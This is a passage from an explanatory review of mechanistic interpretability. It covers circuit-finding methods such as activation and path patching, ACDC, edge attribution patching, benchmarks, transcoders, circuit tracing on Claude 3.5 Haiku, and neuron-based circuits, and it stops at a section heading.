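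They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They also wondered whether the effect was peculiar to this task, but it occurs in others too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out an attention layer in a model that was recalling facts, another attention layer increased its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces some of the compensation to layer normalisation, which needs no backup part. Removing a head's output can shorten the residual stream's vector, and layer normalisation then scales up what is left. In one small model, removing a helpful head in the last attention layer could increase the logit difference this way.

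Backup heads make it hard to say what belongs in a circuit. They contribute little on an ordinary run, so an account of how the model normally picks "Mary" could leave them out, but they are needed to explain what would happen if the name movers failed. Wang and colleagues wanted their circuit to match the model both in normal use and when parts are disabled, so they included all eight backup heads.

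### How much do the 26 heads explain?

When the other heads' outputs were replaced with averages, this 18% of the model's heads produced a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. The odds in favour of "Mary" fell from about 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1.

The 87% comes from comparing two averages, so errors on individual sentences can cancel out. If the circuit scored 2 too high on half of the sentences and 2 too low on the rest, the averages would match. According to a later comment on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, a reviewer of the paper raised the choice between a mean and a mean absolute difference, and the commenter agreed with the criticism.

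As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a circuit of just 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the negative heads, the backup heads and a few others. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. The case for the larger circuit therefore rests on tests in which the researchers removed heads, either at random or a whole class at a time. In these tests, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the full model, while the smaller circuit failed in cases where the full model kept working.

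But the larger circuit didn't pass every test of this kind. Wang and colleagues also searched for the sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model differ most. For the worst set, their logit differences were 3.09 apart, almost as much as the full model's entire logit difference. The sets found by the search made little sense as groups; one consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Given the size of the gap, something outside the 26 heads must also affect the task, but the researchers didn't find out what.

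They also acknowledged that they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" or how the backup heads take over. They did not work out what the MLP blocks contribute, although the logit difference drops to −1.1 without the blocks after the first. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up in size, they again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of those heads did not attend to either name.

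### Comparing the two cases

Both circuits rely partly on inhibition. In InceptionV1, curves facing the wrong way suppress a curve detector, and in GPT-2 small, repeating a name suppresses attention to it. Researchers also found that in both circuits, several similar parts do each job. This made the curve detectors easier to understand, because one explanation could cover all the rotated copies, but it made the GPT-2 small circuit harder to understand, because when one copy is removed, others can take over and hide the effect.

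The IOI circuit covers more of the route from input to output than the curve circuit does. It runs from the words of the sentence to a prediction, although it leaves out the MLP blocks. The curve circuit ends in the middle of the network, so it can explain why a neuron responds to the rim of a cup, but not why InceptionV1 then labels the picture "cup".

The two circuits were also tested in different ways, and each test addresses something the other leaves open. Rebuilding the curve detectors tested whether the explanation is good enough to produce the behaviour, but a hand-built network might detect curves by a somewhat different method from the original. Knocking out heads in GPT-2 small tested whether the model depends on particular parts, but a set of heads can pass that test even if researchers have misdescribed what the heads do. Wang and colleagues partly addressed the risk of misdescription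 by using their explanation to predict a failure. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", then adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" as well should cause more mistakes. The model did make many more mistakes on such examples, but when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it chose the wrong name only 0.4% of the time. They admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

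All the IOI results depend on which sentences were chosen. The curve circuit depends less on chosen inputs, but calling its neurons curve detectors still means choosing which pictures count. When the neuron Cammarata studied fires, it usually fires weakly, often at images that Cammarata had labelled as containing no curve. When activations are weighted by strength, full and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to misfires and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed when labelling, and a closer look revealed such curves in many of the images.

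## How are circuits found?

Most methods for finding circuits copy activations from one run of a model into another, or estimate the effect of doing so. Wang and colleagues did this by hand, a few connections at a time. Later methods automate the search and differ mainly in how many runs of the model they need and which connections they tend to miss.

### From a behaviour to a subgraph

Once researchers have chosen a behaviour, a metric and a set of prompts, they need a second set of similar prompts to which the model should respond differently. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) pairs "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", with "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris". The first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted one.

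The corrupted prompt determines what the search can find. Changing the Colosseum to the Louvre reveals parts that process the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian ("Il Colosseo è dentro") reveals parts that track the language. The search misses parts that do the same thing on both prompts, such as any that represent that the answer will be a city.

Next, researchers choose a computation graph and test its parts, usually starting with large ones such as whole layers and moving on to heads, neurons or single connections. While exploring, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing as little as possible between the two prompts, because this narrows down what information each part carries. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend using corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly depends on. The model should still show the behaviour when every part outside the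 circuit takes its value from the corrupted prompt.

The automated methods find a subgraph, but *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that they don't explain what its parts do.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment, activation patching, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one part's output with the saved one.
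3. See how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" have changed.
4. Repeat for every part of interest.

If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the part was carrying information about the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda call this "noising" because it puts corrupted activations into a clean run. It tests whether the part's clean output is necessary for the right answer. "Denoising" puts clean activations into a corrupted run and tests whether the part's clean output is enough to restore the right answer.

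The two directions can find different parts. Suppose A and B both feed C, and all three output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If C computes A AND B, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If it computes A OR B, one input is enough. Patching A alone gives these results:

| | Noising A (clean run, C starts at 1) | Denoising A (corrupted run, C starts at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0, so C changes | 1 AND 0 = 0, so C stays the same |
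| C = A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1, so C stays the same | 1 OR 0 = 1, so C changes |

Patching B alone works the same way. Noising therefore finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, give a formula for how far two patches depend on each other:

interaction = effect of patching both − effect of patching the first − effect of patching the second

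With noising, patching either input of the AND changes C by −1, and so does patching both, so the interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Patching either input of the OR has no effect, but patching both changes C by −1, so the interaction is −1. We can predict the effect of a combined patch by adding the effects of single patches only when the interaction is zero.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small provide something like an OR, since another head can supply the name when a name mover fails. Backups usually compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70% from *The Hydra Effect*, which leaves about 30% of the original part's effect that researchers can still detect by noising.

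Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit. In a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved output already reflects the clean head and both clean words. Denoising the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still missing. Someone who used only denoising might conclude that the neuron was the whole circuit. Noising would show that the model also needs the head and both words.

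### Path patching

Patching a part, like ablating it, measures its influence along all routes at once. Path patching changes only what one part sends to another. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the IOI circuit back from the output.

In the three-part transformer from earlier, C reads x + a + b, where a and b are the outputs of A and B. Let a′ be A's output on the corrupted prompt. If we patch A in the ordinary way, B reads x + a′ and outputs b*, so C reads x + a′ + b*. To patch only the path from A to C, we hold B at its clean output and give C the sum x + a′ + b. To patch only the path from A to B, we let B read x + a′ but give C the sum x + a + b*.

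This separates two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A also affects C directly, and B reads A's output to boost or cancel it.

The drawback is the number of paths to test. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B. That is about three times the figure given earlier for the same model, because Sun splits each attention head into its query, key, value and output. Testing every edge separately takes at least one model run per edge for each pair of prompts.

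### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated this search in 2023 with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). It scores a subgraph by its KL divergence from the full model, which measures how far apart their next-word probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. The researcher picks a threshold, τ, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph, and call the current subgraph H.
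2. Go through the parts in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge entering a part, replace its message with the corrupted one and run the model.
4. If this raises H's KL divergence by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals in place, which makes it more careful than a method that scores every edge in the full model, but the tests have to run one after another. Small losses can also add up, because τ limits the damage from each removal but not the total.

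ACDC uses noising, so it can miss redundant components. When it tests the first input of an OR, the other input keeps the output unchanged, so ACDC removes the first. Removing the second would then change the output, so ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer containing an OR, and ACDC returned only one of the two inputs. Which input it keeps depends on the order of testing.

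On GPT-2 small, ACDC's results were promising but incomplete. On a task of completing a range of years, it recovered all five types of component that an earlier study had identified by hand. On the IOI task, a run on 50 sentences from a single template took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor and returned nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, but missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges and included negative heads, as well as several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. When the researchers used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, no threshold recovered the negative heads, which makes sense because removing them raises the logit difference. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours, even on a model this small.

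### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those separate tests with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which tells us how much the metric would change if we nudged an activation slightly. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every activation at once. The estimated effect of corrupting an edge is

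score = (corrupted message − clean message) × gradient at the clean run

The messages are vectors, so edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results to score each edge. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, rank the edges by the size of their scores and keep the top k. They warn that EAP doesn't work with KL divergence. The divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero.

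The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a steady rate as the message moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. It can be badly wrong when a unit is saturated, meaning its output no longer changes when its input does.

Suppose an edge carries the value 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. It feeds a unit that passes on its input up to a maximum of 2, and each point of the unit's output adds 3 to the logit difference. The clean value therefore contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the corrupted value contributes 0, so the true effect of corrupting the edge is −6. But changing the clean value slightly, to 4.9 or 5.1, has no effect because the unit's output stays at its maximum. The gradient is therefore 0, so EAP estimates the effect as (0 − 5) × 0 = 0 and puts the edge at the bottom of the ranking.

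EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) avoids this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values:

| Message | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, so the estimate is (0 − 5) × 1.2 = −6, which is exactly right. Five points won't usually give the exact answer, but they can reveal an edge that the clean gradient misses.

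EAP-IG has two main versions. EAP-IG-inputs blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in different proportions and runs the model on each blend. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model one layer at a time, which takes many more runs.

Blending the inputs also helps with redundancy. Conmy and colleagues wrote their OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The ReLU is off at the clean values, so both gradients are 0 and EAP misses both inputs. If we instead move x and y from 0 to 1 together, each gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Each gradient averages 0.5, which gives each input a score of −0.5. The method now finds both inputs, but their scores would be the same if each contributed half of the output independently. Tan and colleagues note that EAP-IG divides such joint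 effects among single edges and doesn't identify which pairs interact.

Relevance patching is designed to handle saturation without the extra runs. It keeps EAP's multiplication but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing the output score back through the network. A common rule for a unit like the one above uses the ratio of its output to its input, which here is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. Multiplying by 3 gives a coefficient of 1.2, so the estimate is again (0 − 5) × 1.2 = −6. But the ratio comes only from the clean run, so the estimate can be wrong. If the corrupted message were 3 instead of 0, the unit would still output 2 and the true effect would be 0, but this rule would give (3 − 5) × 1.2 = −2.4. Integrated gradients would give 0, because the gradient is 0 everywhere between 3 and 5.

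### Learning which edges to keep

A third approach treats the search as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge gets a mask value z between 0 and 1, which training adjusts. In one common version, the edge then carries

z × clean message + (1 − z) × corrupted message

Training minimises the difference between the masked model's predictions and the full model's, plus a penalty for each edge left on. The researcher then rounds every mask to 0 or 1, and the edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit. Edge Pruning learns these masks for edges, and DiscoGP also learns them for individual weights.

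Because all the masks change together, this approach can account for how edges interact. But with the saturated unit above, training can lower z from 1 to 0.4 without affecting the predictions, because 0.4 × 5 = 2 is still enough to reach the maximum. If training stops there and the researcher rounds 0.4 down to 0, the circuit loses an edge it needs. Some methods reduce this problem by switching each edge fully on or off at random during training, with the mask setting how often the edge is on.

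A flexible search can also find circuits that aren't there. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights of a small transformer so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences, then searched it for a subgraph that matched the original model's predictions. A good method should fail at this. All the methods did better on the real model, but a gradient-based ranking and a learned-mask method called Subnetwork Probing also made some progress on the shuffled one. Subnetwork Probing made more progress when it replaced activations with zeros.

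The cost of each method looks like this for one pair of prompts, using Sun's graph of Gemma 2 2B and five blends for EAP-IG:

| Method | Runs of the model | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge | One forward pass per edge | Over 79,000 |
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge tested, in sequence | Up to about the same |
| EAP and relevance patching | Two forward passes and one backward | 3 |
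| EAP-IG-inputs | One forward and one backward pass per blend | 10 |
| EAP-IG-activations | The same, repeated for each of 26 layers | 260 |
| Learned masks | One forward and one backward pass per training update, in sequence | Depends on the number of updates |

### How the methods compare

The first comparisons tested methods against circuits that people had found by hand. On the IOI task, Conmy and colleagues scored each method's choice of edges on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is chance. With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC scored 0.87, Subnetwork Probing 0.82 and the gradient-based ranking 0.79. With logit difference as the metric, the order reversed, and ACDC scored 0.59, Subnetwork Probing 0.71 and the gradient-based ranking 0.84. The hand-found circuits were also a doubtful standard, since such circuits can include edges that don't matter and omit others that do.

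The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark mostly avoids the need for an answer key. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, used four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each method produced circuits of several sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges. One of the two scores measures how far these circuits are, on average, from reproducing the full model's preference for the right answer, so lower is better. Some of the results were:

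| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across the benchmark, but not on every task. On the harder science questions with Llama, plain EAP scored 0.18 and EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.22. The researchers ran the learned mask and the patching of every edge only on the two smallest models. On the larger models, the learned mask needed too much memory and patching every edge took too long.

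Patching every edge did badly on Qwen, even though it measures exactly what EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the method takes so much compute that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge alone, while a circuit leaves out thousands of edges at once. A rough estimate can therefore work better if it happens to reflect the combined effect more closely. In the OR example, patching either input gives 0, but blending the inputs finds both.

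The choice of replacement values affects the ranking too. Methods that used activations from corrupted prompts beat those that used averages. But the benchmark also uses activations from corrupted prompts to fill in the missing edges, so this isn't strong evidence that these values are better in general.

Later in 2025, three teams entered eight methods in a public competition based on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report improvements from two fairly simple ideas. One team averaged the scores from several methods, including three versions of EAP and a version of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another team recalculated EAP-IG scores on different samples of the data and dropped edges whose effect switched between positive and negative. This team also changed how it picked edges from the ranking, and its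 circuits were often the closest to the full model. But on the colour questions with Llama, its circuits were much worse than EAP's, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09 for EAP. A third team scored whole paths from input to output, which worked well for IOI on GPT-2 small (0.02) but poorly on Qwen (0.57).

The averaging team did best on the benchmark's other score, which is higher the more strongly a circuit favours the right answer. Its circuits for IOI on GPT-2 small scored 2.43, where 1 means matching the full model on average. A method can score this high by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, so a high score doesn't mean the circuit is a good copy of the model. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, because the best method depends on the score. They didn't compare running times, so we can't tell how much extra computing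 time the improvements take.

### Learning from circuits that are already known

All these methods start from scratch for each new model and task. Graph Circuit Learning, which Tan and colleagues introduced in August 2026, instead learns from examples what circuit edges tend to look like. It uses a graph neural network, a network that takes a graph as input and passes information between its connected parts. For each edge, the network receives the clean and corrupted activations and the gradients, and returns a score for how likely the edge is to belong to the circuit. Once trained, the method needs about as many runs of the model being studied as EAP does, plus one run of the graph network.

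Training the graph network requires models whose circuits are known for certain, and there is no established way to get those for ordinary language models. Tan and colleagues used small artificial transformers instead. Each one starts as a short program, such as one that reverses a list. Software compiles the program into transformer weights, and researchers then train a second transformer to carry out the same steps with more natural-looking weights. Tan and colleagues trained the graph network on 25 of these cases and tested it on 16 others.

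Graph Circuit Learning's median score was 0.946 on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. When the researchers cut the connections that let edges exchange information, the median fell to 0.926, so looking at edges together seems to help a little. That comparison used circuits of ten fixed sizes. When the researchers considered every possible cutoff instead, its median was 0.945, behind EAP at 0.960, EAP-IG at 0.975 and ACDC, the oldest of the four methods, at 0.979.

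A method can also score high on this scale while making many mistakes, because true circuit edges are rare. In the median test case, they made up 5.7% of all edges. When Tan and colleagues allowed each method no more edges than the true circuit had, Graph Circuit Learning's median precision was 53%, so nearly half the edges it chose were wrong, and it found 46% of the true ones. ACDC's median precision was 71%, and it found 56% of the true edges. Tan and colleagues present their results as preliminary and have not yet tried Graph Circuit Learning on a real language model.

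## Should the parts of a circuit be attention heads, neurons or learned features?

Researchers have to choose what a circuit's nodes are before they can search for it. That choice largely determines how big the circuit will be and how easy it will be to read. Circuits made of large nodes have fewer parts. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit with only 26 heads, but those heads also do other things on other text, so a label like "name mover" describes a head's role only on that task. Smaller nodes tend to have narrower roles, but there are far more of them. Gemma 2 2B has about a thousand neurons for every head or MLP block.

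Most of the disagreement is about how to divide the MLP blocks. One option is to use their existing neurons, and the other is to train a second network to express what the blocks do in terms of features. For several years most researchers preferred features because polysemantic neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2026 several teams argued that the neurons had been usable all along.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

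A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool Gorton used on the curve detectors, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a vector of activations and computes a strength for each feature, and most of these strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. If "French" is active at 3 and "question" at 2, the SAE reconstructs the vector as 3 × the French direction + 2 × the question direction. Training rewards the SAE for matching the original vector and penalises it for using many features at once.

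Marks and colleagues used such features as the nodes of what they called sparse feature circuits. An SAE never matches the original vector exactly, so these circuits can also include the leftover part as a node, called an error node. Marks and colleagues' benchmark tests whether a model follows "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later reused this benchmark.

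SAE features are awkward to connect, though. A feature before an MLP block affects a feature after it through the block's neurons, and each neuron's response depends on everything else in its input. The effect of one feature on another therefore changes from sentence to sentence. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an SAE describes what is represented at one point, while a transcoder describes how the block transforms it.

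A transcoder reads the MLP block's input and predicts its output, using its own sparse features in place of the neurons. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The direct effect of an early feature s on a later feature t is then

effect = activation of s × (decoder of s · encoder of t)

The activation depends on the input, but the product in brackets, called a virtual weight, does not. If s has an activation of 4 and the virtual weight is 0.5, s adds 2 to t's total input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this way of building circuits and tested it on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Its transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and how readable people found the features.

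*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders and SAEs on a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few fixed vectors, one for each active neuron. The transcoder's vectors had a 52.6% higher average similarity to these true vectors than the SAE's did. This is good evidence that transcoders are the better tool when a block works by adding up a few readable pieces, but it doesn't show whether blocks in ordinary models work that way.

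### Circuit tracing, step by step

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method built on transcoders. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others on one prompt. Anthropic researchers developed it on a small 18-layer model and then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

**1. Train a cross-layer transcoder.** Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to that point:

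predicted output at ℓ = Σ (decoder from layer k to layer ℓ) × (feature activations at layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, plus a penalty for active features. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

The second step is to build the replacement model, which is the original model with the transcoder's features in place of its MLP blocks. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

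**3. Freeze the attention patterns.** The researchers run the original model on the prompt under study and record where each head attends. They then hold these patterns fixed, along with the scaling factors used in layer normalisation. The heads still move information, but nothing in the graph can change where they attend.

**4. Effects between features.** With those parts frozen, each feature's input is a sum of other features' activations, each multiplied by a weight. If "Texas" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes "Austin", and "say a capital" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the same feature, the two edges contribute 1.2 and 1.0, for a total of 2.2. The weights include any route through the frozen heads, so they can differ between prompts.

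The fifth step is to add error nodes, each of which holds the difference between an original MLP block's output and the transcoder's prediction. With these errors added back, every activation matches the original model's exactly on this prompt. But nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace the circuit back past it.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, and a setting that pruned less left 236. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

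**7. The researchers test the graph on the original model.** The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. They suppress or boost a group of features in the original and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Cross-layer features shorten the paths people have to follow. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

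### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. After grouping the features, Lindsey and colleagues found these main paths:

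```
Dallas   ->  Texas  -----------+
                               +-->  say Austin  -->  "Austin"
capital  ->  say a capital  ---+
```

They concluded that the model does take the two steps, although it also uses a shortcut alongside them.

The first tests suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

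In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the original prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that answer, so this result is strong evidence that Haiku represents the state as a separate step. Substituting features for places other than US states also worked in some cases, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

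Some of the other checks provide weaker evidence than they appear to. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer necessarily agree with the graph. They point this out, and treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

### How often does it work?

Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, by their own estimate. They stress that the published examples are successes, and even in these they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

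Frozen attention causes many of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Induction heads find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word after it, but the graph contains only a connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show why the heads attended to that word, which is what we wanted to know. The same problem would arise with Mary and John, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. The older method, which uses whole heads as nodes, suits that circuit better.

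Error nodes can also outnumber features. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They could see that features related to refusal were active, but not what had activated them. The graphs also include only active features by default, so they miss cases where the model's behavior depends on a feature having been switched off.

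Learned features aren't always easy to interpret either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs the word. Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features, which is one reason to group features by hand.

The researchers could check their labels for addition features because they could run every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. From ordinary text alone, the researchers had mistaken one of these for a feature that detects sums ending in 5. They made many such mistakes, and expected labelling to be much harder for tasks such as refusals, where no one can list every possible input.

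### Can a transcoder get the right answer in the wrong way?

A transcoder is trained to match outputs, and it can do so with a different calculation from the one the network uses. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, shows that this can happen even in a tiny network that computes absolute values, when the training data contain a repeated input. A simpler, made-up example is a network of three neurons, each of which copies one number from input to output. The training inputs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and, very often, (1, 1, 1).

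A faithful transcoder would use three features on (1, 1, 1), one for each neuron. But the sparsity penalty favours using fewer, and a transcoder can manage with one:

- A memorised feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes to all three outputs. It is 1 on (1, 1, 1) and 0 on the other training inputs.
- Each of the other three features responds to its own number minus half of the other two. The first, for example, computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), which is 1 on (1, 0, 0) and 0 on the rest.

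This transcoder makes no errors in training and never activates more than one feature at a time there. But on the new input (1, 1, 0), the original network outputs (1, 1, 0) and the transcoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0). Anyone who studied the transcoder would also wrongly believe that the network has a special mechanism for (1, 1, 1).

The note on the Transformer Circuits Thread argues that ordinary transcoders can be unfaithful to the model only to a limited extent, because each replaces a single step and has to match the model again immediately afterwards. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, they can rewrite a circuit with several steps as a sum of one-step circuits, which keeps the behaviour the same but removes the intermediate steps.

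Ameisen and colleagues noticed something similar. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in layer 1, which made the graph easier to read but hid the reinforcement. So the short paths that make cross-layer transcoders attractive may exist partly because the transcoder changes the mechanism.

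*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on a previously studied task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. It reports features in GPT-2 small that clearly relate to large numbers and later dates. But earlier work had found neurons that promote years after whichever starting year the prompt gives. One of the most influential transcoder features promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support "62" even after 1790. Another was active only for starting years whose last two digits were 06 to 14. Goodfire chose the features using one prompt, so others may cover the remaining years, but the transcoder would still have split one general mechanism into many narrow ones.

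Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well their graphs predict what happens in the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. They then made the same changes in the original model and in the version the graph is based on. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore seem fairly reliable over short distances but much less reliable for long chains.

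*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes one proposed remedy, Jacobian matching. It trains the transcoder to match both the block's output and how that output changes when the input changes slightly. In the made-up network, this would penalise the memorised feature, because raising x₁ slightly from (1, 1, 1) should change only the first output, but the memorised feature changes all three.

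### Circuits made of neurons

Using neurons as nodes avoids the problem of imitation because neurons are already part of the model. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that neuron circuits need not be too large, which had been the usual objection to them.

Arora and colleagues used the benchmark with "The parents are" on Llama 3.1 8B, and made two changes to earlier practice. First, they measured each neuron's activation inside the MLP block. Earlier comparisons had treated each number in the block's output vector as a "neuron", although a weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together by that point. Measuring inside the block made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think this is because the block applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a meaning that individual numbers in the output don't have.

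The second change was to rank the neurons by relevance patching instead of integrated gradients. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and removing them eliminated almost all of that preference. Circuits of SAE features did no better at the same size. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example on an instruction-tuned version of Llama. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons.

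This is evidence against the claim that researchers need learned features to get small circuits. It is weaker evidence about whether neuron circuits are easy to understand, since a circuit of 200 neurons can be small and still confusing. The agreement task also has only two possible answers, which is much less to explain than everything a model might output next.

Ameisen and colleagues had already reached the opposite conclusion. Both kinds of transcoder they tested did far better than neurons on every measure they used. But their neuron baseline set one threshold for the whole model and zeroed every neuron below it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tried several other ways of thinning out the neurons. Transcoders were about average at reproducing the MLP blocks' outputs, but using them moved the model's next-word predictions considerably further from the original than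 any neuron version did. According to the paper's subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, the effort of training a transcoder sometimes goes into recovering neurons the model already had.

### Are the neurons readable?

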